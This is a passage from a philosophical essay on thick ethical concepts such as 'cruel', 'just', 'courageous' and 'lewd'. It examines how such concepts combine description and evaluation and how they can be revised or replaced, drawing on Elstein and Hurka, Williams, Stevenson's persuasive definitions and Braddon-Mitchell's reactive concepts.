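The formula also limits how far such a change can go. If the grandchildren had started to call any division that produced the most happiness "just", Elstein and Hurka think there would be no settled answer to whether they still had the same concept. It is vague whether a distribution's effects count among the properties it has as a distribution. Some would call the new usage a rival view of justice, and others would say the grandchildren had abandoned the concept of justice.

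Blackburn later reached a similar position in a different way. In a passage from 2013 that Kirchin quotes, he analysed "pig-headed" as resolute under pressure from others, and unduly so. On this analysis, people's attitudes determine where on a single scale of firmness pig-headedness begins. A community that came to value firmness more would presumably set that point higher and call fewer people pig-headed. Kirchin thinks a single scale would not work for "just", because rival theories of justice can appeal to quite different properties.

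Elstein and Hurka offer their first pattern as an answer to McDowell because, on that pattern, nobody can work out which distributions are just from the meaning of "just" alone, without making an evaluation. The answer seems less complete than they suggest. They assume that if a property makes one distribution good, it makes every distribution with that property good. An outsider might therefore notice that the elders call all and only equal divisions just, and he could then predict their verdicts without asking why they value equality. But his predictions would fail once the grandchildren began to judge divisions by need, and he couldn't tell whether they were still talking about the same thing.

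### An evaluation inside the description

Every just distribution is good, on the formula above. Elstein and Hurka call this a global evaluation because it applies to everything under the concept. They think that virtues and vices also involve an embedded evaluation, which occurs inside the description and applies to something other than the act or trait itself. An act is courageous, roughly, if:

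1. it is good;
2. the agent accepts harm to himself, or a risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm; and
3. any act that has this feature is good because of it.

Elstein and Hurka offer this analysis for the many cases in which the reason for taking a risk is the good it may achieve. The word "goods" in the second clause expresses the embedded evaluation, which concerns what the agent is trying to achieve. They say the Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous because the good of preserving Greek civilisation far outweighed the evil of their deaths. A man who resists a robber who demands "A nickel or your life" is merely foolhardy, because a nickel is not worth dying for.

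Suppose some of the Spartans' admirers come to think that the society the Spartans died for was not worth preserving. By the formula, they have to stop calling the stand courageous, even though they have learned nothing new about the battle, admire courage as much as ever, and mean the same thing by "courageous" as before. Someone who came to believe that no cause is worth a human life could still admire the courage of going to certain death for a cause, but she would have to conclude that nobody has ever shown it.

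Many people will object that soldiers can fight courageously for a bad cause. Elstein and Hurka can partly agree, because they often combine their two patterns. They think the concept of courage leaves open whether the goal must be good or whether the agent need only blamelessly believe it is. Someone who takes the more lenient view can reject the Spartans' cause and still call them courageous. But that view doesn't cover a soldier who knows his cause is wicked and holds his position anyway. Anyone who thinks him courageous must find some other good he was risking his life for, such as the safety of his comrades, or reject the formula.

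Some embedded evaluations compare one value with another. Elstein and Hurka treat nepotism as caring more about one's own child, compared with strangers, than the child's happiness warrants from a parent's point of view. Suppose a community thinks a child's happiness should count ten times as much to a parent as a stranger's. A father who cares twenty times as much about his child's happiness as about a stranger's is then nepotistic. If the community later raises the figure to thirty, he is no longer nepotistic, though neither he nor the meaning of the word has changed.

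The embedded evaluation also affects judgments that use other concepts. On Elstein and Hurka's account, integrity involves sticking to a significantly good goal despite temptations and distractions, so a man who keeps adding to his beer-mat collection while the Nazis rise to power does not show it. If people change their minds about whether a goal is good, they may have to reconsider who showed integrity or courage in pursuing it, and whether anyone ought to have given money to the cause.

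With this pattern, Separability can better explain the case of the neglected dog. Hilary Putnam had argued that "causes deep suffering" could not be the descriptive part of "cruel". Surgeons before anaesthesia caused great pain but were not normally cruel, and someone who debauches a young person to prevent him from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka reply that cruelty depends on motive and that the harm need not be pain. On their view, a cruel person causes some evil because he desires it or is indifferent to it.

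The dog's owner is indifferent. If letting a dog starve causes it to suffer, then neglect met the old criterion for cruelty, and the parents misapplied it. If not, Elstein and Hurka could say that the meaning of "cruel" leaves open which relations to an evil are bad, just as they say that "benevolent" leaves open which favourable relations to a good are good. Either way, the children can keep the concept. The analysis can also explain why loud music is a poor candidate for cruelty, if the evil has to be serious.

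### Losing the global evaluation

Valence revision is harder for Elstein and Hurka to explain. They adapt Allan Gibbard's analysis of "lewd". In their version, to call an act lewd is to say that it is wrong and that it has certain unspecified properties, to do with exceeding limits on sexual display, that make any act wrong. A speaker who thinks no display is wrong on such grounds can't say that something is lewd but harmless, because "lewd" includes "wrong". She has to say that nothing is lewd. If she still applies the word to the displays her neighbours call lewd, she has given it a new meaning or is only reporting what they would say.

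Hare's analysis has the opposite strengths. It lets her keep a neutral sense of "lewd", but it implies that every change in the description creates a new concept. Kirchin finds a related trade-off between explaining how people can disagree about a single concept and allowing its evaluation to vary. He tries to adapt the first pattern to "elegant", since elegance can make one poem better and be the greatest failing of another. In his adapted version, an elegant thing is good, bad or neutral, and it has unspecified properties, related to looking refined and efficient, that make things good, bad or neutral. Kirchin suspects that this formula is so loose that it gives too little guidance on how to apply the concept.

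One could avoid the trade-off by using different analyses for different words, which Kirchin thinks is the best course for anyone who accepts Separability. "Just" might follow Elstein and Hurka's first pattern and "tidy" might follow Hare's. But "lewd" seems to need both analyses. People argue about which displays are lewd, as they might over the couple kissing at their wedding, and some people who understand the word don't condemn any lewd displays.

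### Criticising a concept

Blackburn argued that people can't criticise a thick concept properly unless they can separate its evaluation from its description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his example of calling adult women "cute". He claimed that people who do this are reacting to an infantile, unthreatening appearance, the men with admiration or desire and the women with envy and emulation. Blackburn thought that a critic could not object to these reactions if the appearance was inseparable from the idea that it deserves admiration or envy, presumably because she could not say what people were reacting to without endorsing the reaction.

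The encyclopedia suggests a reply for defenders of Inseparability. They can hold that "cute" has no separate parts and still accept that calling a woman cute implies something about her appearance, to do with looking infantile and unthreatening. A concept can imply something without having it as a component, as being a horse implies not being a wombat. The critic can then say that no feature of this general kind makes it appropriate to admire or envy an adult who has it.

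This reply needs only a partial description of what people call cute. On Elstein and Hurka's first pattern, the meaning of "cute" would also contain only a partial description, so a critic who accepts Separability may have no fuller description to rely on. The example therefore does little to support Separability. It is more of a problem for anyone who thinks that a person can't understand "cute" without seeing cute women as admirable. Defenders of Inseparability have to explain how the concept can be evaluative through and through if a critic can understand it and reject the evaluation.

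### What keeps "good" the same

Elstein and Hurka's analysis implies that the two generations of villagers shared a single concept of justice only if they meant the same thing by "good". If the elders had meant "pleasing to the gods" and the grandchildren "helpful to people", "just" would have changed its meaning too, and the two generations would be talking past each other. The analysis explains the stability of "just" by relying on the stability of "good", which it does not explain. Elstein and Hurka treat the thin concepts as unanalysable so that people with different theories of goodness can all use their formulas.

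Eklund imagines a community that praises different things than we do but still means what we mean by "good". This speculative case gives some reason to think that "good" is more stable than "just". But "good" may be no easier to apply than the thick words. McDowell doubted that anyone could reduce moral judgments to general principles. Elstein and Hurka reply that if this is impossible for "good", we should expect it to be impossible for "courageous" too, because a courageous act aims at something good. They conclude that such doubts do not count against Separability. That seems right, but it also means that on their analysis the application of "courageous" is no more predictable than our judgments about which ends are good.

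Some defenders of Separability rely less heavily on a few thin concepts, but the problem remains. Christine Tappolet's analysis of "courageous" follows Burton's but replaces "good" with "admirable", so its stability depends on "admirable" instead. In 2020 Brent Kyle proposed the Expansion View, on which a thick concept is a thin one with a qualification built in, much as "ready" can mean ready for work or ready to party. In his rough example, to be courageous is to be true to a good cause despite risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many reckless acts also fit this description. Kyle's view doesn't need the claim that certain features of an act make it good, but the result for revision is much the same, because the Spartans' admirers would still have to withdraw "courageous" once they no longer thought the cause good.

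Elstein and Hurka also need thin concepts to come before thick ones, in the sense that a goal's goodness explains why sticking to it shows integrity. The encyclopedia calls this general view Thin Centralism and counts Hare and Blackburn among its supporters. An opponent could accept the formula for integrity but reverse the explanation. Perhaps we can tell whether a goal is good in the relevant way only by first judging whether a person who sticks to it shows integrity. The thick concept would then determine how the thin one applies.

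Elstein and Hurka answer that there would then be as many kinds of goodness as there are virtues, so a person could know that a goal was worth dying for without knowing whether it was worth pursuing despite distractions. If the Spartans' stand was courageous, refusing money to abandon it would surely have shown integrity. It is hard to see why that would follow if courage and integrity depend on different kinds of goodness. Elstein and Hurka allow that a thick judgment can be evidence for a thin one. For example, if it is benevolent to want other people's good, and also to want their pleasure, then pleasure must be good. But they think the thin judgment explains the thick one.

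Their argument works well against someone who treats each virtue in isolation, but less well against the view that thick and thin concepts depend on each other and neither comes first. Susan Hurley compared "good" with "colour", which nobody could understand without understanding some particular colours. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that perhaps nobody could understand "red" without understanding "colour" either. If "good" depends on "courageous", "kind" and "just" in this way, a community that revised enough of its thick concepts might also change what it meant by "good". It could not then point to "good" as proof that its thick concepts had kept their meaning.

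## Accounts on which thick concepts have no separate parts

Defenders of Inseparability do not treat "bad" as a component of "cruel", so they need not base the stability of "cruel" on that of "bad". But they hold that "cruel" both describes and evaluates, and they must explain how. They can't assign the two functions to separate parts of the concept, and they can't call it both wholly evaluative and wholly non-evaluative without contradiction.

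It is easier to explain how a thick concept describes than how it evaluates, because a concept can imply something without having it as a component. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a person must grasp some of these implications to understand the word. Anyone who understands "selfish", for example, knows that a selfish person gives herself some priority over others. Roberts thinks that a defender of Inseparability need not even claim that a thick concept has such implications. A rough description of tactful acts might mention concern for other people's feelings, but she allows that someone might think of a tactful act that shows no such concern.

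The evaluative job is harder, and defenders of Inseparability disagree about whether a thick concept evaluates by way of a thin one.

### Brutality as a way of being bad

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance*, Harcourt and Thomas's *Thick concepts, analysis and reductionism* (2013) relates thick concepts closely to thin ones, comparing the relation between "brutal" and "bad" with the relation between "red" and "coloured".

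The comparison uses a distinction that the logician W. E. Johnson introduced in 1921. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinates vs. Determinables* explains, we can define a square as a polygon with four equal sides and equal angles. We can't define red in this way because, if we leave wavelengths aside and keep to our ordinary understanding of colour, only redness itself distinguishes red things from other coloured things. Johnson called red a determinate of the determinable "coloured".

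Harcourt and Thomas propose that being brutal is a specific way of being bad, just as being red is a specific way of being coloured. On their account, "brutal" describes more than "bad" does, but nobody can define it by adding a non-evaluative feature to "bad". It is evaluative because whatever is brutal is bad to some extent, which gives people a reason to avoid it. As in Hurley's comparison between "good" and "colour", thin concepts need not be more basic than thick ones.

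The comparison with colour fails in several ways. Nothing can be both red and yellow all over, but an act can be both selfish and brutal. It is also unclear how to settle whether cruelty is a way of being bad or a way of being wrong. The most serious difference is that red things must be coloured, while many philosophers think a rude remark may be neutral or even called for. Harcourt and Thomas could insist that a rude remark is always bad to some extent and that its benefits sometimes outweigh this. That sounds right for a rude interruption that saves someone from embarrassment, but not for lewdness at a carnival, because a reveller who sees nothing wrong with overt sexual display does not think anything had to outweigh it.

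If "lewd" relates to "bad" as "red" relates to "coloured", then nobody can drop the evaluation and keep the concept. The reveller who still sorts displays into lewd and not lewd must have replaced the old concept with one that covers roughly the same things. Revising a concept's extension also looks like replacing it. If people began to call orange things red, we would say they had changed the meaning of "red", and nothing about redness would have given them a reason to include orange things.

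Harcourt and Thomas might say instead that the children who called neglect cruel had learned to see something their parents missed, as an apprentice dyer learns to see the red in a cloth that used to look brown. But then the children's concept has not changed, and they have only become better at applying it. The comparison with colour seems to rule out a single concept that develops.

### Evaluating without saying "good" or "bad"

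Dancy proposed in 2013 that thick and thin concepts are alike in having what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls intrinsic practical relevance. We may need to hear that a walker is thirsty, or lost in a desert, before we see why it matters that there is water behind the next hill, but we need no such addition to see why it matters that an act would be courageous. Someone is competent with "water" if she can tell what is water, but to be competent with "rude" she also has to know the ways rudeness can affect what people should do. Those effects vary, so Dancy can accept that rudeness is usually out of place but sometimes exactly what the situation needs.

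His account depends on a disputed theory of reasons. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it is suitably related to her own motivations. If Williams was right, courage and water both matter to a person because of what she already cares about. Objectionable concepts raise a further doubt. Many people think that an act's lewdness makes no difference to what anyone should do. If they are right, "lewd" has no intrinsic practical relevance, and it becomes less clear why "courageous" should have any.

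Dancy's account leaves more room for a concept to develop than the comparison with colour does. A community that comes to admire rude answers to bullies still has the concept of rudeness, because competent speakers always knew that rudeness can count in different ways. A community that no longer understood why lewdness had ever mattered would have lost the concept, even if its members still picked out the same displays. The account gives little guidance about how many of the old practical differences people can forget before they lose the concept. It also doesn't explain why neglect should start to count as cruel, because it concerns what follows from calling an act cruel.

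Roberts offers more on that point. She starts from properties and works back to concepts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument of Roberts's *It's Evaluation, Only Thicker* (2013), a concept is evaluative because it ascribes an evaluative property, and it ascribes a property when its content gives the definition of what that property is. A property is evaluative if:

1. it has an intrinsic link to human concerns and purposes;
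2. various lower-level properties can each make something have it, but none of them is necessary; and
3. those lower-level properties do not guarantee it, because some further features must also be present.

Cruelty seems to meet all three conditions. We care about it for its own sake. Kicking a dog can be cruel, and so can teasing a shy child, but a cruel act need not involve either. And teasing is not cruel if, for instance, the child is in on the joke.

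The encyclopedia objects that evolutionary fitness, the capacity of organisms to survive and reproduce in their environment, also meets the conditions but is not an evaluative property in the relevant sense. A white coat can make a hare fitter in snow, though other hares are fit without one, and a white coat does not help if the snow melts. Roberts could reply that fitness has no intrinsic link to human concerns, since fit organisms existed long before people did. That reply would depend on what makes a link intrinsic, and the encyclopedia adds that a condition restricted to distinctively human concerns would exclude too much.

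The second and third conditions help with the neglected dog, whether or not they work as a definition. If no lower-level property is necessary for cruelty, then letting a dog starve can be cruel in the same sense as beating it, even if the earlier cases all involved an attack. If the children's word still ascribes the same property, they have kept the concept, the owner was cruel all along, and the parents were wrong about him. If the word now ascribes a different property, the children have replaced the concept. The three conditions cannot settle which of these happened, because they distinguish evaluative properties only from other kinds of property, not from one another.

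Kirchin drops the assumption that an evaluation has to be positive or negative. He thinks that thick concepts are as purely evaluative as thin ones and differ only in being more specific. We learn more about Maddy if we hear that she is wicked than if we hear that she is bad, but in his view the extra information doesn't come from a second, descriptive ingredient. On what he calls the conservative view, an evaluative concept must express a clear positive or negative stance every time someone uses it. He prefers the liberal view, on which a concept can be evaluative even in uses that express neither. For example, a critic who calls a painting macabre may be neither praising nor faulting it.

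This raises the question of what makes such a use an evaluation. Kirchin thinks it is a matter for judgment, which probably depends on how central a concept's positive and negative uses are to our understanding of it. He accepts that this leaves a large grey area, and his most radical candidates for evaluative concepts are "similar" and "relevant". According to the encyclopedia, it is unclear whether he has widened the class of evaluative concepts or has left many concepts with no definite status. Either way, the drawback seems considerable, because if "similar" might be evaluative, then calling "cruel" wholly evaluative tells us much less than we expected.

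Kirchin has the best explanation of "lewd". He holds that a thick concept can express approval in one case and disapproval in another, so he can say that the reveller and the neighbours who condemn her share a concept. If condemnation of lewdness faded over several generations, the concept could drift into the grey area without being replaced. His account explains extension revision less well, because being able to use a concept for both praise and blame gives nobody a reason to apply it to new things.

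### Knowledge in the hypertraditional society

Williams's claim that reflection can destroy knowledge concerned an imaginary "hypertraditional" society, whose members hardly ever reflect on their thick concepts. Suppose they call a girl "forward" if she is too bold with men, and a woman there knows that her sister was forward at a wedding.

Williams first had to show that this could be knowledge. He required that the woman believe it, that it be true, and that her belief not be true by accident. Someone who sees that a die has come up six meets the last requirement, because he would have believed it was a four if it had been one. The woman seems to meet it too, because she would take the judgment back if she found out that a man had spoken to her sister first and that her sister had only answered him.

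Williams argued that whether the judgment can be true depends on how much it implies. On what he called an objectivist model, the members of the society are trying, like everyone else, to find out the truth about values. Their judgments then have general implications that they have never considered, much as an ancient opinion about the stars has implications that a later astronomer can reject. On a nonobjectivist model, the judgments are part of the way the members have come to live, so a member who calls the sister forward is not claiming that people ought to judge girls in this way.

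Williams concluded that the woman has knowledge on the nonobjectivist model and almost certainly lacks it on the objectivist one, because the wider implications of her judgment would probably not survive examination. He also thought that reflection typically disturbs or replaces traditional concepts and, as things stand, provides no comparable knowledge in their place. If the woman asks whether "forward" is a good way to judge girls and finds she can no longer think in those terms, she loses what she knew about her sister. She still knows who spoke to whom at the wedding, but on Williams's view she had known more than that.

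Williams's account of the loss limits how thick and thin concepts can be related. The members of the society must be able to use "forward" without having "good" and "bad", which they acquire only through reflection. So Williams must deny both that thin concepts come first and that the two kinds depend on each other. If thick concepts come first, the woman needs them to acquire the thin concepts with which she then discards some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to throwing away a ladder after climbing it, and doubts that the position is stable. If thick and thin concepts have no general connection, it is hard to explain why asking whether something is good should tend to make people lose a thick concept.

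### What the woman has lost

*Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* (Moore 2003) defends part of Williams's claim by comparing it with less surprising cases. A juggler who thinks about his movements may no longer know how to go on, and a flustered examinee who wonders why they were about to write "Early Gothic" may no longer know that it is the right answer. Nothing about their knowledge prevents them from keeping it while they reflect. Reflection need not destroy the woman's knowledge either, but if it does, she cannot get it back while she keeps reflecting.

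According to Moore, she can still understand "forward" as a historian understands the concepts of a vanished society. She can even see that her old judgment was knowledge, although she can no longer make it. This answers the objection that she must have forgotten something or discovered that she was wrong. Moore names Blackburn, McDowell, Putnam and J. E. J. Altham among those who disagree with Williams. Moore himself argued against Williams in 1991, and his later defence of Williams is only partial.

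The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Mark Richard and Väyrynen with the more direct reply that she can keep the concept and either give it a new point or stop using it. For example, she might start using "forward" as praise and tell her daughter that it is good for a girl to be forward.

Putting the concept aside hardly conflicts with what Williams said. He agreed that people can understand a concept they do not use, so the dispute there is mostly about what counts as having a concept. The first option does conflict with his view, because if the woman can say in her own voice that her sister was forward, and mean by it what she used to mean, she has kept the knowledge and lost only her disapproval.

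This reply assumes that the old evaluation was never part of the concept's identity. Richard and Väyrynen should have little trouble accepting that. The encyclopedia lists Richard among the supporters of Separability, and Väyrynen holds that speakers convey the evaluation by using a thick word, though it is not part of the word's meaning. Williams would not accept the assumption, so the reply alone cannot refute him. However, the reply does not require Separability. Kirchin denies that a thick concept has parts but allows one concept to express both praise and blame, so he could accept that the woman has kept her concept.

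The reply also assumes that she can still apply the word. When her daughter writes to a man she has never met, the woman has to decide whether this is forward. If she decides by imagining what the old villagers would have found too bold, she still depends on their disapproval, though she doesn't share it. If she goes by what she herself admires, she may soon apply the word to different girls, which would weaken her claim to have kept the concept.

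### Changing a concept from inside

Williams was interested in questions that put a whole concept in doubt, but most revision probably begins with smaller questions, such as whether a particular girl was forward or a particular owner cruel. Roberts's earlier work, *Shapelessness and the Thick*, describes a position on which people settle which features make an act tactful case by case, by evaluating the act, and nobody can specify those features in advance. People can therefore apply a concept to something new without violating a formula. Suppose a village has always called it cruel to beat a dog. Its people come to say the same of shutting a dog in a hot shed, then of chaining one out of reach of water, and finally of not bothering to feed one. On Hare's analysis, they have adopted a new concept each time they changed the description, whereas on the position Roberts describes, they may have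 used one concept throughout.

The villagers must also have reasons for these steps, or their usage has merely drifted. Pryor (2009) argues in *Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge* that a group develops a thick concept because it already has interests in how people treat one another, and these interests could supply the reasons. The group singles out certain characteristics for praise or blame because encouraging or discouraging them serves its interests, and nobody can properly understand the concept without grasping why the group singled them out. Perhaps people came to speak of cruelty because they wanted to protect creatures at someone's mercy. The unfed dog is as much at its owner's mercy as the beaten one, so the villagers have a reason to group neglect with the older cases. A neighbour who plays loud music may be a nuisance, but he does not usually have anyone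 at his mercy.

A defender of Separability will want to use this explanation too. If people can state the interest behind "cruel", the defender can include it in an analysis as an embedded evaluation, as Elstein and Hurka do with the goods in their formula for courage. Pryor would object that the interest explains which characteristic the group selected, so the facts and the reasons were never independent. But even if Pryor is right about how concepts begin, people might still be able to separate the two later.

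Roberts's position also makes it harder to argue with someone who refuses a step. She holds that defenders of Inseparability must be holists, who think that a feature that makes one act tactful may make another tactless. She also holds that they must deny that there are any useful general principles about tact. Suppose a villager accepts that the hot shed and the chain are cruel but won't accept that neglect is. The others can't show that he is inconsistent by pointing out that all three dogs suffered at their owners' hands, because that fact might count differently in the third case. They can describe the dog's last days to him and ask him to compare the cases again. People often give reasons this way, but it gives an onlooker no independent way to tell whether the villagers have understood cruelty better or only talked one another into a new habit.

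Inseparabilists can therefore explain gradual and reasoned revision as long as the point of a concept stays roughly the same. They have more trouble when the point changes. Suppose the women of the hypertraditional society first decide that a girl who answers a man's question is not forward, then that one who starts a conversation isn't either, and so on, until "forward" covers only girls who pester men who want to be left alone. The word used to serve an interest in keeping girls quiet and now serves an interest in protecting people from unwanted attention. Anyone who thinks that a concept's point makes it the concept it is should say that the women have replaced the concept, though they didn't do so at any single step. The boundary between revising a concept and replacing it is then vague, but this is no special problem for Inseparability, since Elstein and Hurka accept a vague boundary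 for "just".

The women also needed reasons for changing the point, and an interest in keeping girls quiet could not supply them. Pryor thinks that any attempt to show that a thick concept is the right one to use will be empty or beg the question, and that noticing this can weaken people's confidence in the concept. But the women could have judged "forward" by their other thick concepts. They could have decided that it was unfair to scold a girl for what her brother did freely, or cruel to shame her for it. If their society was like most, they already judged people as unfair or cruel. Williams said that many traditional societies contain some reflective criticism, and that he imagined one without it only for the sake of argument. In an ordinary society, people can use some of their thick concepts to revise another and still keep most of what they know.

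## Redefining a word while keeping its evaluation

The women who narrowed "forward" did so one case at a time, perhaps without noticing. A speaker can also try to change what a word covers all at once, by announcing what it really means and relying on the word to keep its praise or blame. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave the classic account of this move in "Persuasive Definitions" (1938), reprinted in *Facts and Values* (1963).

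### Stevenson's example of "culture"

Stevenson distinguished a word's conceptual meaning, which is roughly its description, from its emotive meaning. Oya (2021), in *Presentación. Las definiciones persuasivas según Charles L. Stevenson*, explains that conceptual meaning is a word's tendency to produce beliefs and other thoughts, and emotive meaning is its tendency to produce feelings. A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new conceptual meaning while leaving its emotive meaning largely unchanged. The speaker uses the definition, consciously or not, to change what people are for or against.

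Stevenson imagined a community in which "cultured" at first meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. People came to prize these qualities, and they used the word in an admiring tone so regularly that in time it aroused admiration by itself. People introducing a public speaker called him "a man of culture" because a list of his reading would have described him equally well but pleased the audience less. People also began to use the word loosely to compliment those who had only some of the qualities. Eventually nobody was sure whether a cultured person had to know about the arts.

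One member of the community values books and museums only as a means to imaginative sensitivity, and thinks them an unreliable one. He grants that a certain person has read widely but asks what this has to do with culture, whose true meaning, he says, is imaginative sensitivity. Nobody has used the word in quite that sense before. If his neighbours accept the definition, they will probably admire sensitive people more and merely well-read people less.

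Stevenson gave two reasons why the definition could succeed. People had first admired the reading and the knowledge of art, but their admiration had since become attached to the word and would outlast some change in its description. The description had also become so vague that they would hardly notice the change. The speaker could have pursued the same end by calling culture "fool's gold", an attempt at valence revision that would have kept the description and turned the praise into contempt. His definition is closer to extension revision, because he changes whom the word covers and means to keep the praise.

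The imaginary community shows only how an evaluation might carry over. Stevenson's real examples are better evidence. Some nineteenth-century critics used "poet" so narrowly that they could deny Alexander Pope the title and the honour that goes with it. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield noticed that builders had begun to sell houses as "homes" before anyone had lived in them. In Latin, "amica" came to mean a concubine as well as a female friend, and it kept enough of its old warmth to make concubines seem less contemptible.

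Redefining a word this way can also fail. Spinoza used "God" for the single substance he believed was all that exists. Defenders of orthodoxy noticed the difference and called him an atheist, and Stevenson concluded that the change had been too abrupt. These examples are anecdotes, and some have other explanations. Stevenson saw, for instance, that "amica" was also a convenient euphemism. Still, the examples make it hard to deny that a word can keep its evaluation after its description changes, at least for a while.

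In 1963, in remarks that Oya translates, Stevenson added a limit on such redefinition. He took "he is courageous" to mean roughly that the man habitually faces danger in an admirable way. The word "admirable" expresses the evaluation, and the rest is a factual core that the rules of the language require. Saying that a truly courageous man always freezes at the sight of danger would only baffle people. A speaker can persuade others for a time that some particular way of facing danger is the admirable one, but anyone who rejects this can easily drop it. Elstein and Hurka find the simple form of analysis in Stevenson, but his 1963 analysis leaves the description incomplete, much as Burton's does.

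### Why the carry-over needs a reason

Persuasive definitions can serve bad causes as well as good ones. Stevenson quotes a character in Aldous Huxley's *Eyeless in Gaza* who mocks the brewers' trade papers for praising "true temperance". He jokes that ordinary temperance means not drinking, while true temperance allows a bottle of claret at every meal and several large whiskies afterwards. A reader who accepted this definition would approve of heavy drinking because he already approved of temperance. But he presumably approved of temperance because drink does harm, which is a reason to disapprove of heavy drinking.

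The man who redefined "culture" as imaginative sensitivity may well have been right that it deserves more admiration than wide reading does. But the warm feeling people have when they hear "culture" is no evidence of that, because they would have the same feeling if he had defined culture as good table manners.

Stevenson did not think all persuasion was wrong, but he insisted on distinguishing it from rational demonstration. In *Persuasive Definition*, Aberdein (1998) calls this kind of definition a suspect form of moral argument but allows that it can be legitimate, which raises the problem of how to tell good uses from bad.

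Stevenson's discussion of the word "just" suggests that a word can keep its evaluation when its description changes. Suppose Ann calls a rent law just, meaning that it lowers rents and treats tenants alike. Ben calls it unjust, because by "just" he means that a law treats tenants alike and lets landlords recover their costs. They agree that the law lowers rents and treats tenants alike but doesn't let landlords recover their costs. Both statements are true in the speaker's own sense of "just", but Ann and Ben still disagree, because she is for the law and he is against it.

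Ben may then learn that the kind of law he prefers leads to more evictions. If he cares about that, he may come to accept Ann's definition. Stevenson thought that evidence can end a dispute in this way, but doesn't always. Two people who know every consequence of a law may still want to praise different things, and he thought only exhortation could then bring them together.

The fact about evictions would have given Ben a reason to prefer Ann's kind of law even if neither of them had used the word "just". This seems to be true of persuasive definitions in general. To justify moving praise to a new description, we need a reason to praise the things it describes, and the redefinition does not supply one. Philosophers who reject Stevenson's view that moral judgments chiefly express attitudes will think that argument can settle more of these disputes than he allowed. They can still accept his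 account of persuasive definition. As Oya points out, that account requires only that the evaluation accompanying some words can survive a change in their description.

A defender of Separability will say that in these cases one component stays while the other changes. But a defender of Inseparability can say that the speaker has replaced one concept with another, and that people's feelings about the word persist from habit. "Culture" is also a convenient example for Stevenson, because in his story people used the word with almost no evaluation before they began to admire what it described, whereas "cruel" may never have had such a neutral period.

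### Concepts that include a reaction

Stevenson explained how a word might acquire its emotive force, but not what happens in a person's mind when she applies the word. David Braddon-Mitchell offers a hypothesis about this in "Reactive Concepts", a chapter of *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett 2020).

Philosophers often suppose that a belief moves someone to act only if she also has a suitable desire. A woman who believes there is a possum nearby may run away, stay to watch it or think about dinner, depending on what she wants. Braddon-Mitchell suggests that some mental states both represent a thing and directly cause a response to it, with no separate desire. In such a state, the woman registers the possum and at once backs away. He calls these states reactive representations and the ability to form them a reactive concept.

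He thinks thick moral terms and racist slurs may involve concepts of this kind. When a racist recognises someone as a member of a certain group, the recognition causes hostility directly, not through a separate belief that members of the group are lazy. The racist is also likely to think the concept truly fits only people who deserve the hostility. So the hostility affects how the racist classifies people as well as how he treats them.

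Braddon-Mitchell finds something similar in "democracy", which at first seems to name certain ways of making decisions. Suppose a committed democrat accepts an excellent account of what makes a procedure democratic, then decides that such a procedure is a bad way to organise society. Braddon-Mitchell expects her to become less willing to call it democratic, and to say that true democracy is something else. If he is right, people can redefine a word without being led by a persuasive speaker. They may keep their favourable reaction fixed and adjust the description to fit it.

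The hypothesis might also explain why some people keep disagreeing even when they agree about the facts. For several years Braddon-Mitchell asked classes of about 400 students about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a copy elsewhere with the same psychology. Roughly 40% were attracted to the view that a person survives if her psychology continues, and roughly 45% to the view that her body must continue. When he left out students who believed in souls, held that the mind is not physical, or thought that deeper metaphysical facts settle what survival is, the rest divided about evenly. These students agreed about what the machine does and understood both theories, and looking up "survival" in a dictionary would not have changed their minds. He proposes that they had different reactive concepts of survival, one that motivates people to preserve their psychology no matter what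 and one that motivates them to preserve their bodies no matter what.

If some thick concepts are reactive, reformers will find them hard to redesign. Anyone who understands a good explanation of triangles has the concept of a triangle. But someone who hears a full explanation of a racist's concept does not start to feel the hostility, and so acquires only a concept of that concept. This helps critics of an objectionable concept, who can understand it without sharing it, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to spread a better concept, because her listeners may understand her definition perfectly and still react as they always did.

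Braddon-Mitchell thinks words are the main means of influence available. A person who hears a neutral name for a group may form only an ordinary belief when she meets one of its members, whereas a slur might have set off the hostile reaction. But a committed racist may have the reaction whichever name he hears, in which case changing the name would not prevent it.

A reaction can also disappear while the belief remains. Someone who grows fond of possums loses the urge to run but still knows when one is in the tree. Similarly, a speaker who stops condemning lewd displays might be left with an ordinary concept of them. But people can recognise a possum whether or not they dislike it. If their disapproval helped determine which displays counted as lewd, the ordinary concept that remains may not cover the same displays.

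Braddon-Mitchell says that whether reactive concepts exist is an empirical question, which his research team was investigating. He argues only that such concepts would explain a great deal. Even if they exist, a reaction is not the same as an evaluation. A man with a phobia of moths may flee from them without thinking there is anything bad about them, and a tired judge may rightly call an act cruel and feel nothing. So the hypothesis may better explain why people find it hard to change how they respond to a word than what makes the word evaluative.

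### Strawson's objection

Philosophers now use the term "conceptual engineering" for the work of assessing concepts, proposing better ones and trying to bring them into use. In the introduction to the volume that contains Braddon-Mitchell's chapter, Cappelen and Plunkett say that someone can live with a defective concept, abandon it, improve it or replace it. The difference between improving and replacing a concept matters because of an objection P. F. Strawson raised in 1963.

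Strawson was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who recommended replacing everyday concepts with more exact ones that are more useful in science. Carnap's standard example replaces a concept of fish that includes whales with one that excludes them. Strawson replied that laying down rules for a scientific concept does not solve a philosophical problem about an everyday one. It serves only "to change the subject", a phrase Sawyer quotes in *Truth and Objectivity in Conceptual Engineering*. Strawson compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

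The objection applies to the story about "culture". If a mother asks whether her son is cultured, and the reformer says no because the boy lacks imaginative sensitivity, the reformer has answered a different question from hers.

Changing the subject is sometimes harmless, or even the aim. Mamin (2025), in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, says that it matters when people want to claim a better understanding of the same thing. His example is the widening of "rape" to include rape within marriage. Reformers want to say that people used to be wrong about what rape is. If the word had acquired a new subject, reformers could say only that earlier speakers were talking about something else.

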